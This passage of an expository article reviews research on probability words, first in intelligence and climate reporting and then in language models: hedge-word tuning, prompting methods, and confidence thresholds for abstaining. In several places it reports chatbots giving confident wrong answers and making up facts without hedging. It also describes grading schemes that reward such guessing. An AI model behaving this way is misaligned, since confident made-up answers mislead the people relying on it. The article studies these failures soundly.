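The rise from 32% to 66% is in average overlap, not in the share of cases that readers understood correctly. The overlap score also penalises readers for being precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–70% is within the official 55–80% but scores 40%. The best estimates are a fairer measure of comprehension, and they show a smaller but still substantial gain from brackets. With brackets, 18% of the best estimates still fell outside the range printed beside the word.

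The link and the hovering feature did little, partly because fewer than half of the people offered them used them. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. Mariners also often ignored a chart's quality grades when they had to switch on an extra layer to see them.

The ranges themselves can also confuse readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "virtually certain" as above 99%. A 95% chance is therefore both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment with the panel's own sentences in which only 21% of readers' best estimates fell within the intended range when they had no guide to the terms, and 30% when the range appeared in brackets. On average,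 readers put "likely" at 54%. The overlapping ranges may not be the only cause, since people's beliefs about climate change also affected how they read the terms. But other research found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends of the range, as in "66–100%", instead of "above 66%".

Another approach is to base the definitions on how readers understand the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. According to Dhami, they asked 61 Canadian and British analysts to rate how well 0%, 10%, 20% and so on could stand in for each phrase. They then set the boundary between neighbouring phrases, such as "likely" and "very likely", at the number that fit both equally well. The analysts ranked the phrases in much the same order as the official lists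 but attached different numbers to them. For climate reports, Ho and colleagues found that definitions built this way worked better than the panel's own.

Wintle and colleagues built a similar list from the public's answers and found it reasonably close to Directive 203. The main differences were at the extremes, where people took "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" to be less extreme than their official definitions. A list built from readers' intuitions is therefore poorly suited to expressing a 1% risk. Individual readers' interpretations will also still differ from the list, because it reflects the average reader.

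### The case against numbers

Printing a number beside each word, or instead of it, would remove most of this ambiguity. Analysts have long objected that numbers suggest more precision than a subjective judgement has. Many also find it unnatural to think in percentages. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts also objected that managers could easily use the numbers to score analysts' performance.

Friedman and colleagues tested the first two objections on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on about 3,000 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, others that there was a 65% chance. The 199 officials who judged the hostage rescue were less willing to act when given numbers, the opposite of what would be expected if numbers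 created an illusion of rigour. On a seven-point scale, their average support for the rescue was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, and their support for waiting for more information was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words.

This is good evidence that numbers don't make decision makers reckless, though it is less clear that they make people more careful. Numbers made no reliable difference to overall support in a second group of 208 officials, who considered several kinds of operation. The choice of number may also matter, since "65%" may have sounded less promising than "likely", which readers in the study by Wintle and colleagues put at about 73% to 75% on average.

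The second experiment gave the sceptics some support. Participants estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers for scoring. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they gave extreme answers more often and were overconfident. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the problem. Discomfort with numbers may also fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Its members resisted the figures at first but grew used to them.

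### Advice hidden in the words

Probability words also suggest what the reader should do. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. The first phrase directs attention to success, and the second to failure. Kent had run into this with "improbable", which makes a 30% chance of an attack sound safe to ignore when it is a serious warning.

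Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how words and numbers affect credibility, using a fictional financial adviser. The adviser said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in a second experiment). Participants then imagined that they had not bought it. They found the adviser who had said "unlikely" less credible than the one who had given a number if the stock rose, and more credible if it fell. They seem to have taken "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and the number as a less definite recommendation. With "likely" and a 70% or 75% chance, where word and number both pointed towards buying, the format made no difference.

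In the second experiment, 601 participants also judged how clear the forecasts were. They said that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. When asked to translate "unlikely" into a percentage, their answers averaged 48%, so many had understood the advice without a clear idea of the odds. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts should give the forecast as a number and make any recommendation separately, with their reasons.

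## Models trained to match hedge words to their confidence

Sherman Kent gave each probability phrase a number but could not get the intelligence agencies to adopt his table. Developers, by contrast, can train a language model to use the same phrase for the same number. It is harder to find the number that represents the model's confidence in a particular answer. Without special training, the model's wording is a poor guide to its confidence.

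### Internal signals and untrained wording

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early twentieth century. They gave it 276 short openings of historical accounts. A third described real events, a third described invented events, and the rest attached an invented detail to a real event. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057 and then presents the art of flying.

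Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, averaged 31 for openings about real events, 75 for those about invented events and 133 for those about real events with an invented detail. The model's internal probabilities therefore separated real history from fiction.

The model's wording did not track how familiar a question was. When the researchers asked it questions, phrases such as "does not know" and "has never heard" appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, an official often begins "this foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy and then gives a detailed answer. The model had picked up this habit, so its "I don't know" did not mark a gap in knowledge, even though the phrase looks like an explicit statement of one.

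Chen and colleagues call the reversed pattern suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. They have firmer evidence that hedging does not rise on unfamiliar questions. None of seven other models, trained on English or Japanese, hedged significantly more on such questions, although five of them distinguished real from invented history. All eight were small models trained only to continue text, not to answer users.

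Commercial chatbots get that later training but can still hedge too little. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

### From ten answers to one hedge

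In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which teaches a model to match its wording to its confidence. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a limited set of its own answers with hedges added. The method needs a list of questions but no answer key.

The researchers first sample ten answers to each question. Sampling means letting the model pick its words at random according to its probabilities, so if two answers are about equally probable, each turns up some of the time. A smaller program then compares each answer with the other nine and counts the contradictions. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that do not contradict it:

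$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{9}.$$

They look this number up in a table of phrases, based on a review of studies of how people translate such phrases into probabilities.

| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely |
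| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely |
| above 0.90 | certain |

Another language model rewrites the answer to include the phrase. A version that needs less compute uses a template to add a short sentence, such as "It is likely.", at the end.

Suppose the question is when a small town's library opened, and the model gives 1911 seven times, 1908 twice and 1923 once.

| Answer | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Confidence | Training sentence |
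|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 7 | 6 | 0.67 | It is likely that the library opened in 1911. |
| 1908 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | It is almost impossible that the library opened in 1908. |
| 1923 | 1 | 0 | 0 | It is impossible that the library opened in 1923. |

All ten sentences go into the training data, including the three with minority answers. The year 1911 appears in seven of the ten, so the training should change how the model words its answers without changing how often it gives each one. After training, the model can hedge without sampling ten answers first. Its most probable reply about the library would be "It is likely that the library opened in 1911."

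### What the tuning gains and costs

To measure success, the researchers compare confidence with decisiveness (*D*), a number from 0 to 1 for how certain a sentence sounds. They use GPT-5 to judge decisiveness, and its ratings closely matched their own on 100 test sentences. The faithfulness of a single claim is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

If "likely" expresses 0.65 confidence, the hedged sentence about 1911 scores 0.98, while the plain sentence "It opened in 1911" expresses 1.0 confidence and scores 0.67.

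The overall score averages these results within each of ten confidence bands and then across the bands, so that a large number of easy questions can't dominate. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 everywhere, so its score in each band equals the confidence in that band, and its overall score is about 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and 1 means that they match perfectly.

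The table shows faithfulness for OLMo2 13B, an open model, on three sets of factual questions. The share of correct answers is in brackets.

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 (23.6%) | 0.53 (44.7%) | 0.53 (66.1%) |
| Original model, with a request to express uncertainty | 0.58 (24.9%) | 0.60 (48.0%) | 0.59 (69.2%) |
| Tuned, hedge inside the sentence | 0.78 (21.9%) | 0.76 (41.4%) | 0.77 (65.7%) |
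| Tuned, hedge after the sentence | 0.73 (23.1%) | 0.74 (41.1%) | 0.74 (64.9%) |

All the training questions came from PopQA, but the improvement carried over to the other two sets. Two smaller models reached 0.71 and 0.79 on PopQA with the hedge inside the sentence. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning then took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A variant that predicts a number instead of choosing a phrase did slightly better, at 0.81 on PopQA, though a number, unlike a phrase, needs no judge to interpret it.

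Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model, and by up to 6.9 points compared with the original model when it was asked to express uncertainty. These figures are rough, because the test counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. That favours long replies that mention several candidates. It would also count "It is almost impossible that Woody Allen directed it" as correct if Woody Allen did direct it.

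In the version with the hedge inside the sentence, more than half of the PopQA replies named an answer but called it "impossible" (34%) or "almost impossible" (20%). When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. Its other samples named Roger Michell, David Burrows and Penny Marshall. The model had no good candidate, but its reply reads like evidence against Elsley. "I don't know who directed it" would have been clearer and at least as faithful.

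The difficulty comes from applying the table to open questions. Low confidence in "yes" supports "no" on a yes-or-no question, but when a question has thousands of possible answers, low confidence in one name gives little indication of which other name is right. A hedging model would do better if it abstained below a minimum confidence, but Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not set one.

### When all ten samples share a mistake

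Suppose the library opened in 1908, but a widely copied web page gives the year as 1911. All ten samples may then give 1911. Because they all match, the confidence is 1 and the training sentence becomes "It is certain that the library opened in 1911." This sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is false.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. Since the training doesn't use correct answers, more of it won't help. Ten samples from one model are not independent evidence, just as the scientific data sets that seemed to confirm the nonexistent Sandy Island all depended on one digitised coastline.

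Samples can also agree when a model has no evidence about the specific case, because a strong default guess can make its answers as consistent as knowledge would. If most villages in its training data had no railway station in 1890, the model may answer "no" ten times out of ten when asked about a village it has never encountered. The tuned model would then word this guess as certain.

Faithfulness is therefore a different goal from calibration, and trying to improve calibration can reduce faithfulness. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested three existing methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, using four models and four sets of questions. Two of the methods cut faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to 0.29 or less. The third, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's probabilities with a single number. It changed faithfulness by less than 0.1 and raised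 it more often than it lowered it.

### Prompts instead of training

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's internal parameters, which companies often keep private, so Liu and colleagues looked for instructions that would work without fine-tuning. They first tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many models sounded almost completely certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped, but the averages were only 0.50 to 0.62 even with the best prompt for each set of questions. The wording of the request made little consistent difference.

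Liu and colleagues' method, MetaFaith, has one language model write instructions for another. The instructions draw on research into metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and tell the model to reflect on its confidence and make uncertainty a core part of its answer. Liu and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that human judges preferred the replies in 83% of comparisons. The 61% is a relative gain, so it would raise a score from 0.40 to about 0.64.

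MetaFaith is far easier to apply, but tuning probably achieves more where it is possible. OLMo2 13B scored 0.56 on PopQA with the best ordinary prompt in tests by Liu and colleagues, and 0.78 after tuning in the other team's tests. The two teams used different judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Does a hedge word keep its meaning?

A model could use hedge words in an unusual way and still be informative, as long as it used them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nine in ten of its samples agreed, regular users could learn what its "perhaps" meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They averaged the confidence of the sentences containing each hedge word, again measuring confidence by agreement among samples.

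Within one set of questions, the average confidence behind a hedge word predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average was applied to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. In several models, the confidence behind a word was higher on sets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" may therefore stand for higher confidence in an answer about a well-documented subject than in one about an obscure subject, and the reader cannot see the difference.

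Small errors can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, but its hedge words all went with nearly the same confidence. Their averages typically differed by only about 8%. If "probably" and "perhaps" go with the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing from which word the model chose.

The models ranked the words consistently from one set of questions to another when the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between rankings (where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. In the models that showed the drop, most of the consistent information came from whether the model hedged, and much less from which word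 it chose.

MetaFaith-style instructions did not solve this. In all four models that Liu and Cohan tried them on, the differences in confidence between hedge words shrank. Such instructions can bring a model's wording closer to human usage on average while making its individual hedge words harder to tell apart.

### How models read "unlikely" and "possible"

The table behind Faithful Uncertainty Tuning works only if people read each phrase as intended. Intelligence agencies found that readers often don't, and models also interpret such phrases differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability words and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

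The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words higher numbers than people did. "Possible" averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, so the models rated these two words about 5 points higher on average. If a model describes a side effect as "unlikely", a patient may think the risk is lower than the number the model gives that word. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak.

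They also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and later asking what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A fixed table of phrases is only useful if the model can apply it in both directions, which these four models could not do.

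Larger models still struggle to express a second kind of uncertainty, which intelligence analysts convey through confidence levels. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the same risk, such as the chance of a flood. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The likelihood phrase should depend on where the estimates centre, and the uncertainty phrase on how tightly they cluster. On a scale where 1 means that the phrases follow the numbers perfectly, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model scored higher on uncertainty. Most models chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the spread, and giving them the summary statistics did not help.

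The test may be harsher than it looks. Even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might call all of them fairly certain. The score also penalised models for leaving phrases unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A model that uses "likely" well may still be unable to show the reader whether its 50% resembles the coin or the village.

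### Hedges, abstentions and scores on the same puzzles

In August 2026, Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B hidden-object puzzles that allow a direct comparison of hedge words, abstentions and numerical scores. On the 150 puzzles with a definite answer, the model rightly expressed certainty in all three formats. On the 300 undecidable puzzles, it was wrongly certain least often when it used hedge words and most often when it gave scores.

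The advantage of hedge words over abstention is less certain than their error rates suggest (14% for hedging and 27% for abstention), because the 14% leaves out 61 replies in which the model listed the possible hiding places or repeated the clues. Across all 300 undecidable puzzles, the model clearly hedged on 206 (69%) and abstained on about 73%. Hedging rises to 83% if the 44 replies that listed hiding places also count as expressing uncertainty, which seems reasonable. The model also hedged correctly less often in other languages, with 64% in Chinese and 44% in Italian, compared with 86% in English by the same measure.

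The experiment also helps explain why models hedge too little. When the researchers switched off the 20 internal features most responsible for uncertainty, the model replaced all 206 correct hedges with flat assertions. Switching off the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. This model appears to express certainty by default and to hedge only when a small set of features overrides that default.

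Numerical scores sometimes work as well as hedge words, or better. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on people's ratings to turn hedged sentences into numbers. They then measured how often a correct answer to a factual question carried more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini reached 67% with hedge words when told to hedge if uncertain, and 79% with numerical scores. On SimpleQA, a harder set, both formats reached 81%.

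Yet the hedge words were better calibrated on PopQA. Their average gap from the true share of correct answers was 0.23, against 0.33 for the scores, although the scores were better at picking out which answers to doubt. The puzzle experiment used one small model and a coarse five-point scale, so it doesn't show that numbers are generally the weakest format. Together, the two studies suggest that developers need to test each format on the model and kind of question they have in mind.

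### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its first edition, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It suggested that a model say something like "I don't know" when it had no leads, and "I think" or "it might be" when it had a leading guess that could well be wrong.

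That ranking places abstention between the two hedged outcomes, so it does not settle when a model should hedge and when it should abstain. The choice depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.8 points, no answer is worth 0 and a hedged wrong answer loses 0.5. Hedging then pays when

$$0.8p - 0.5(1-p) > 0,$$

which means when the probability *p* of being right is above about 0.38. If a hedged wrong answer loses 2 points, as it might in medicine, the threshold rises to about 0.71.

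Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and transparent about their confidence. A model could do this by using hedge words, stating its confidence as a number or abstaining. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would meet only part of that standard, because a model can report its confidence faithfully even when that confidence is badly calibrated.

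## Stating a confidence threshold and asking models to abstain below it

OpenAI's early ranking of outcomes did not specify the penalty for a mistake, but a user or an examiner can state one in the prompt. A model that could apply the stated penalty would adjust how readily it guesses, without retraining. Most tests of language models neither state nor apply a penalty for mistakes.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

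In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained. The researchers, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, blame such errors on how models first learn and how developers grade them.

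In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and it can pick up spelling this way because spelling follows patterns. But no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only produce a plausible one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a pretrained model makes up facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because their share can be used to estimate how much the training text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it doesn't apply to the finished model, because later training can teach it to abstain.

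Most tests then discourage abstention by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else (the case λ = 0). A model's best guess always has some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know", which always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scoring guide could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

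Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how this affects a ranking. The last column gives each model's score after deducting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

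In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many mistakes. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that reporting confidence is enough. A model that gave only wrong answers could still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to each. They think withholding such answers is often better, particularly when readers ignore low-confidence warnings.

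### Putting the penalty in the prompt

They propose the "open rubric", a test question that comes with its own scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the prompt includes an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and a note that abstaining earns 75% of the marks. This reward is equivalent to an error penalty of λ = 3. Correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn 1, 0.75 and 0, and subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

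In February 2026 the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, each increase in the threshold made the models abstain more. At λ = 1, stating the rule also raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, while Gemini 3 Pro, already at 0.43, gained only 0.03.

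At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better to abstain on every question. The average score per question is

$$\text{coverage} \times \frac{a - t}{1 - t},$$

where *a* is the share of given answers that are correct. It is negative only when *a* is below *t*. The models had been told to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, and fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

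The researchers also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard: having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Under open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty. The gain at zero penalty is weaker evidence for the safeguard, because the researchers replaced it there with a step that picks the better of the two answers.

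Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Their scheme also has no category for graded hedges, since it counts every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

### One line outweighs the threshold

A model given a confidence threshold may abstain more simply because the prompt contains the word "abstain", without comparing anything with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages in the later training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main test had 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

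On 500 of these questions, Moon independently varied the stated threshold, using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
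| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though the rule calls for more abstention at a higher threshold.

Abstention was already at 93%, so it could not rise much further. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and a stricter threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points.

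Other wording changes also had large effects. At the same threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without naming a threshold produced 55%.

The extra line had one clear use, which was to make abstentions easier to recognise. Without it, many abstentions contained neither an answer nor an explicit refusal. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this kind, and a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none of them. A fixed reply gives software a specific phrase to detect, but it does not make the model abstain on the right questions.

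At 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower under the rule without the line than they would have by always abstaining. These scores alone don't show whether the checkpoints knew too little or chose badly when to answer, because even when forced to answer, they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions. Moon designed two further checks to tell these explanations apart.

### Reversed decisions and supplied probabilities

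A model that gives its answer a 0.6 probability of being right should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75 and above. If the probability is 0.95, it should answer at both 0.5 and 0.9. A model that follows the thresholds and doesn't change its confidence would never abstain at 0.5 but answer at 0.9, because its confidence would have to be both at most 0.5 and above 0.9.

Moon asked every question at five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99, and counted such reversals. Without the extra line, they affected 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, with an average of 13.5%. Some reversals may not be mistakes, since reading a different threshold could itself change the model's estimate. With the line, reversals almost disappeared, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because a model that abstains on every question would also have no reversals.

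In the second check, the model does not have to estimate its own confidence. Moon showed each checkpoint a question and the checkpoint's own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, repeated the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. It should abstain at both thresholds if the probability is 20%, and answer at both if it is 95%.

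Moon scored the responses by how much less likely the model was to give its answer when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is the average drop at probabilities where the rule calls for a change (60% to 85%), minus the average drop where it does not. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037. A model that followed the rule with a gradual transition could score as low as 0.22, which is still about six times the observed average.

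When Moon posed the same problem without a real question, the average rose to 0.18. A familiar question and answer therefore seem to interfere with applying the rule. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied number. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number but still hardly responded to the threshold.

Doing well on this check, which requires comparing two numbers in the prompt, did not guarantee that a model would make the same comparison for its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on a smaller version of the check, but a stricter threshold raised its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points, even with the extra line.

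These results cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested. Those four at least abstained more often as the threshold rose. On a comparable set of hard factual questions, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold itself, a program can. Moon first made each checkpoint answer every question. In a fresh chat, the checkpoint then saw the question with its answer and had to choose between "True" and "False". The probability it assigned to "True" was its raw confidence score. Moon converted these scores into probabilities by checking how often answers with similar scores had been correct. The program then released only the answers whose probability exceeded the threshold.

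This guarantees that coverage never rises as the threshold rises. The table compares the cut-off with the extra line on the same 500 questions.

| Threshold | Answered, extra line | Answered, outside cut-off | Correct among answers, extra line | Correct among answers, outside cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

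At a threshold of 0.5, the cut-off scored clearly higher for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it let through many more answers that were worth giving. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. At 0.9 the cut-off was slightly ahead, but it let through so few answers that it barely beat abstaining on every question.

The comparison favors the cut-off because Moon converted the scores using answer keys for the same set of test questions. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, the cut-off at 0.75 led to answers on 29% of the questions and did worse than always abstaining. In the other direction, the cut-off was too cautious but still did better than the extra line at 0.5. Using unconverted scores at 0.75 also did worse than always abstaining. Liu and Cohan found a similar problem with hedge words, whose meaning shifted from one set of questions to another.

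To use such a cut-off, a developer therefore needs questions that resemble the ones users will ask and have known answers. For the finished OLMo 3 model, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat always abstaining at 0.75, but 100 were too few.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold, using example prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. After training, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training examples. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction undid its caution too. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, though Moon ran that experiment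 only once.

### What drives the decision inside a model

A model that fails to follow a stated threshold can still use its confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. They first required each model to choose an answer and measured its confidence in that choice, then added an option to abstain.

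GPT-4o now abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty or subject did. With no threshold in the prompt, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how that activity differed between questions the model was confident about and questions it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while the model was answering. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

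The researchers chose the two groups of questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in abstaining, so the pattern they added may contain a direct tendency to answer as well as confidence that the answer is right. The share of the model's answers that were correct changed little, from 59% at the low end to 54% at the high end, so adding the pattern mostly changed how often the model answered.

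When Kumaran and colleagues stated thresholds in the prompt, GPT-4o abstained more as they rose, but it often abstained even when its confidence was well above the threshold. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%. According to the formula the researchers fitted to its decisions, at a stated threshold of 75% it would need about 96% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain. Of the four models, only DeepSeek gave its own confidence and the stated threshold roughly equal weight.

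The prompt's wording also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that a model can combine its confidence with a threshold given a suitable prompt, which is compatible with Moon's finding that models often don't.

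Abstention also depended on how confident each model said it was when the researchers separately asked it to rate its confidence in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did, but they still helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce its decision to answer or abstain. Before the model had written a word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "Don't know". The stronger of the two matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

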